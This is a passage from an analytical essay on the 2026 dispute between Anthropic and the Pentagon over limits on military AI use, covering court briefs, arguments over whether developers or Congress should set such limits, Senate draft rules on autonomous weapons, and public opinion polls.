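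Some people with military experience agreed. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven when Google's employees rebelled against it, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". According to OPB, he wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", especially not for fully autonomous weapons. His opinion carries some weight because he had less sympathy for Google in 2018.

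AI companies have also encouraged the enthusiasm that they now warn against. In Newswav's *Anthropic’s stance against military use of AI underscores growing skepticism*, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, gave Anthropic half the blame "for driving the hype". She gave the Pentagon the other half for firing the people who would have advised it against "stupid uses of technology". Customers who have heard a model praised for years may reasonably be suspicious when the seller calls it unfit for a particular job, though a model can be very good at programming and still bad at recognising a lorry.

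The developer's other argument is that nobody should have to take part in something they think is wrong. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the California court. They argued that developers' own restrictions are an important safeguard while no law governs these uses. They worked for Anthropic's competitors, so they had no obvious commercial reason to help it.

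Most of Anthropic's other supporters in court argued for something narrower than a developer's right to set limits. Retired senior military officers objected mainly to the government punishing a company that had displeased it. TechNet and three other trade groups complained in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding. They warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. A judge could accept all of these arguments and still think that any supplier the Pentagon picks should allow every lawful use.

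Later briefs came closer to defending the limits themselves. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They claimed that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms to Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026).

Even if Anthropic's two bans are wise, other executives might use the same power badly. If the chief executives of the few frontier developers all set the same limit, it can become a national policy that nobody voted for. An executive could refuse to let tax inspectors use a model to audit his other businesses, or support an army only while its government approved his mergers. When Elon Musk declined to extend Starlink's coverage near Crimea, his personal view of the risk of escalation helped determine whether an attack could succeed.

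Anthropic's defenders can answer that the government can still buy another model if a company refuses, whereas a government order leaves the company no choice. They can add that a limit published before the sale and applied to every buyer is harder to abuse than a decision made during an operation. Anthropic says it has never tried to restrict the Pentagon "in an ad hoc manner". This defence is convincing while several companies sell comparable models, but much less so if one company has a model nobody can match or if all the companies refuse together.

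### Whether the objection is to the model or to the use

Anthropic defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability and its ban on mass surveillance mainly on moral grounds. These reasons don't support giving the decision to the same people.

Suppose Claude mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher in two of every hundred drone images. Anthropic may be the first to know this, and being elected doesn't help officials know it. The case for letting elected officials set the limits is therefore weak when the question is how often the model errs. But the error rate doesn't determine whether the risk is worth taking. A commander whose city is under attack might accept a weapon he would never use in peacetime, and armies have always used weapons that sometimes miss.

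The developer's knowledge therefore supports a duty to warn the buyer much more clearly than it supports a right to forbid the use. If a later model made the mistake once in ten thousand images and human analysts made it once in a hundred, reliability alone would be a reason to prefer the model.

Anthropic knows no more than anyone else about how much privacy Americans ought to have. Its best argument for setting a limit on surveillance resembles that of a conscientious objector, who refuses to fight but doesn't decide whether the country goes to war. That argument supports refusing to sell Claude for surveillance, but the refusal doesn't protect the people being watched if the Pentagon can hire a company with fewer scruples. Anyone who thinks the surveillance is wrong no matter who supplies the model needs a law against it.

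Autonomous weapons also raise a moral question that testing can't settle. Some people object to a machine killing without a human decision, even if it never hits the wrong target, because no person has judged that the target should die. Anthropic doesn't seem to share this objection, since it offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable.

### The case for Congress

Alan Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, argued in February that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of the Pentagon or Anthropic. A statute can bind every agency and supplier, including an agency that runs an open-weight model, whose use no developer can restrict. It would also remain in force after Hegseth and Amodei leave their jobs. Members of Congress also debate and vote in public. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly wanted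 lawmakers to debate the limits openly and write them into law (ITIF, 2026).

Congress is slow, however. In March, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described the dispute as a symptom of gridlock. In 2023, members of both parties proposed one of the least controversial limits on military AI, a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Three years later, after developers had released several generations of models, senators were still trying to enact a version of it.

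Supporters can reply that Congress has a regular chance to legislate, because it has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades. The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a research group on law and AI. One created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on advanced AI. Another required a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses.

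The reply is weaker because those provisions left so much of the rule-writing to the Pentagon. Still, Congress can pass a useful law without keeping up with every new model. A rule that a named officer must answer for each attack would apply to a model released next year as well as to one from 2024. Contracts could set limits until Congress acts, as the OpenAI and Google employees suggested.

### What Congress has drafted

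Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, by Just Security's count, in time for the Senate Armed Services Committee to consider them for the fiscal 2027 defence act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the committee's text mainly to a bill from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

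The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer remove it by rewriting a directive. It would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, step in or stop it, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

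These rules are looser than Anthropic's. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Senate draft would probably permit the six-hour drone mission against missile launchers that Anthropic's policy forbids, if the weapon passed its review and an operator could watch the drones and call them off. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the operator could do neither, and lawyers would have to decide whether a drone that flies home when it loses contact is safe enough. The record of target selection could also be a problem, because a language model can give a plausible reason for its answer that isn't what produced it.

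OpenAI's contract restricts the use of AI to direct weapons independently only where some rule requires human control. The draft might strengthen the contract, because a statute requiring a means of manual control could count as such a rule.

Much would also depend on testing, which the draft assigns to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. A small office could end up approving weapons it hasn't had time to test properly.

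The committee's text is less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills, so it does least about the use that seems to need a law most. Separate bills would require agencies to get a warrant before they buy or search Americans' data, but those bills have stalled.

The committee's text would create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate Senate bill covers incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA, a news site. Such reports would be useful, but a supplier can only report what it sees, so the contractors and officers who run a system like Claude Gov would need to report as well.

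Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, criticised a draft of the defence act for lacking clear standards on how the military tests and deploys advanced AI. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits in the final version.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's bill, S. 4784, failed a procedural vote on 14 July, and the full Senate had not returned to it by mid-November, Greenberg Traurig reported. Committee staff have been working out a compromise between the two bills. They were still negotiating on 28 November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

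The law firm's examples of unresolved differences include a new command for robotic systems and limits on contractors' share buybacks, but not the rules on autonomous weapons. The negotiators may agree on those rules, or the firm's clients may care more about buybacks. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Congress starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Reed, who co-wrote the original text, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the rules would have a good chance of returning.

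### What the polls asked

Pollsters asked Americans about these questions several times in February and March 2026. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation commissioned the earliest poll, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Two advocacy groups paid for others, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about military uses of AI but not about who should decide on them. The table summarises the questions and gives the main answers.

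| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February, 1,976 adults | Do technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees? | 67% yes |
| The same poll | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict, 29% full access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate, 12% require the uses, 16% ban the company from US business, 31% not sure |
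| Demand Progress, 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access to a company's AI? | 53% no for military operations, 66% no for analysing citizens' personal data |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | What if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it |
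| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Do you support the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes? | 45% support, 44% oppose |

More people sided with the companies than with the military whenever pollsters made them choose, but the size of the lead depended heavily on the wording. In the first poll, support for company limits fell from 67% to 53% when the question mentioned full military access as the alternative. Voters polled by Change Research preferred the company to the military by 42% to 17% when asked in general terms. When the pollster described the actual dispute, named Hegseth and dropped the option of a compromise, they preferred Anthropic to Hegseth by 47% to 31%. Political loyalty probably influenced many of these answers, since Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14% and Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%.

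Support for forcing a company to cooperate varied even more. Only 12% chose it in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, but 35% of ITIF's respondents supported using emergency laws to compel a company. In the first poll, people could choose to negotiate, to require the company to allow the uses, or to expel it from the American market, which is harsher than anything Hegseth did. There was no option for people who thought the government should buy another model, which may help explain why 31% were unsure.

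The surveillance results depend on wording too. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", 24% said yes and 62% said no. Quinnipiac's question mentioned security but not Americans, and respondents split almost evenly. Quinnipiac also phoned people at random, while the other pollster surveyed people online, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

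These results give limited support to the claim in Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* that "all lawful uses" runs counter to public opinion. The paper's main evidence is that 80% of adults want the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slows development. But someone could want such rules and also want the Pentagon to use AI for everything the rules allow. ITIF's result of 53% to 29% is better evidence for the claim, though 56% of respondents in that poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

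None of the questions in the table listed Congress as an option for who should decide, but some of Change Research's respondents who answered "something else" said Congress should. ITIF also asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, and the military and AI companies got 14% each.

The polls also suggest that better technology might not remove people's doubts. In ITIF's poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any lethal force. A better model could change the first answer, but the second statement was not limited to current AI. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted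 both the tool and a human.
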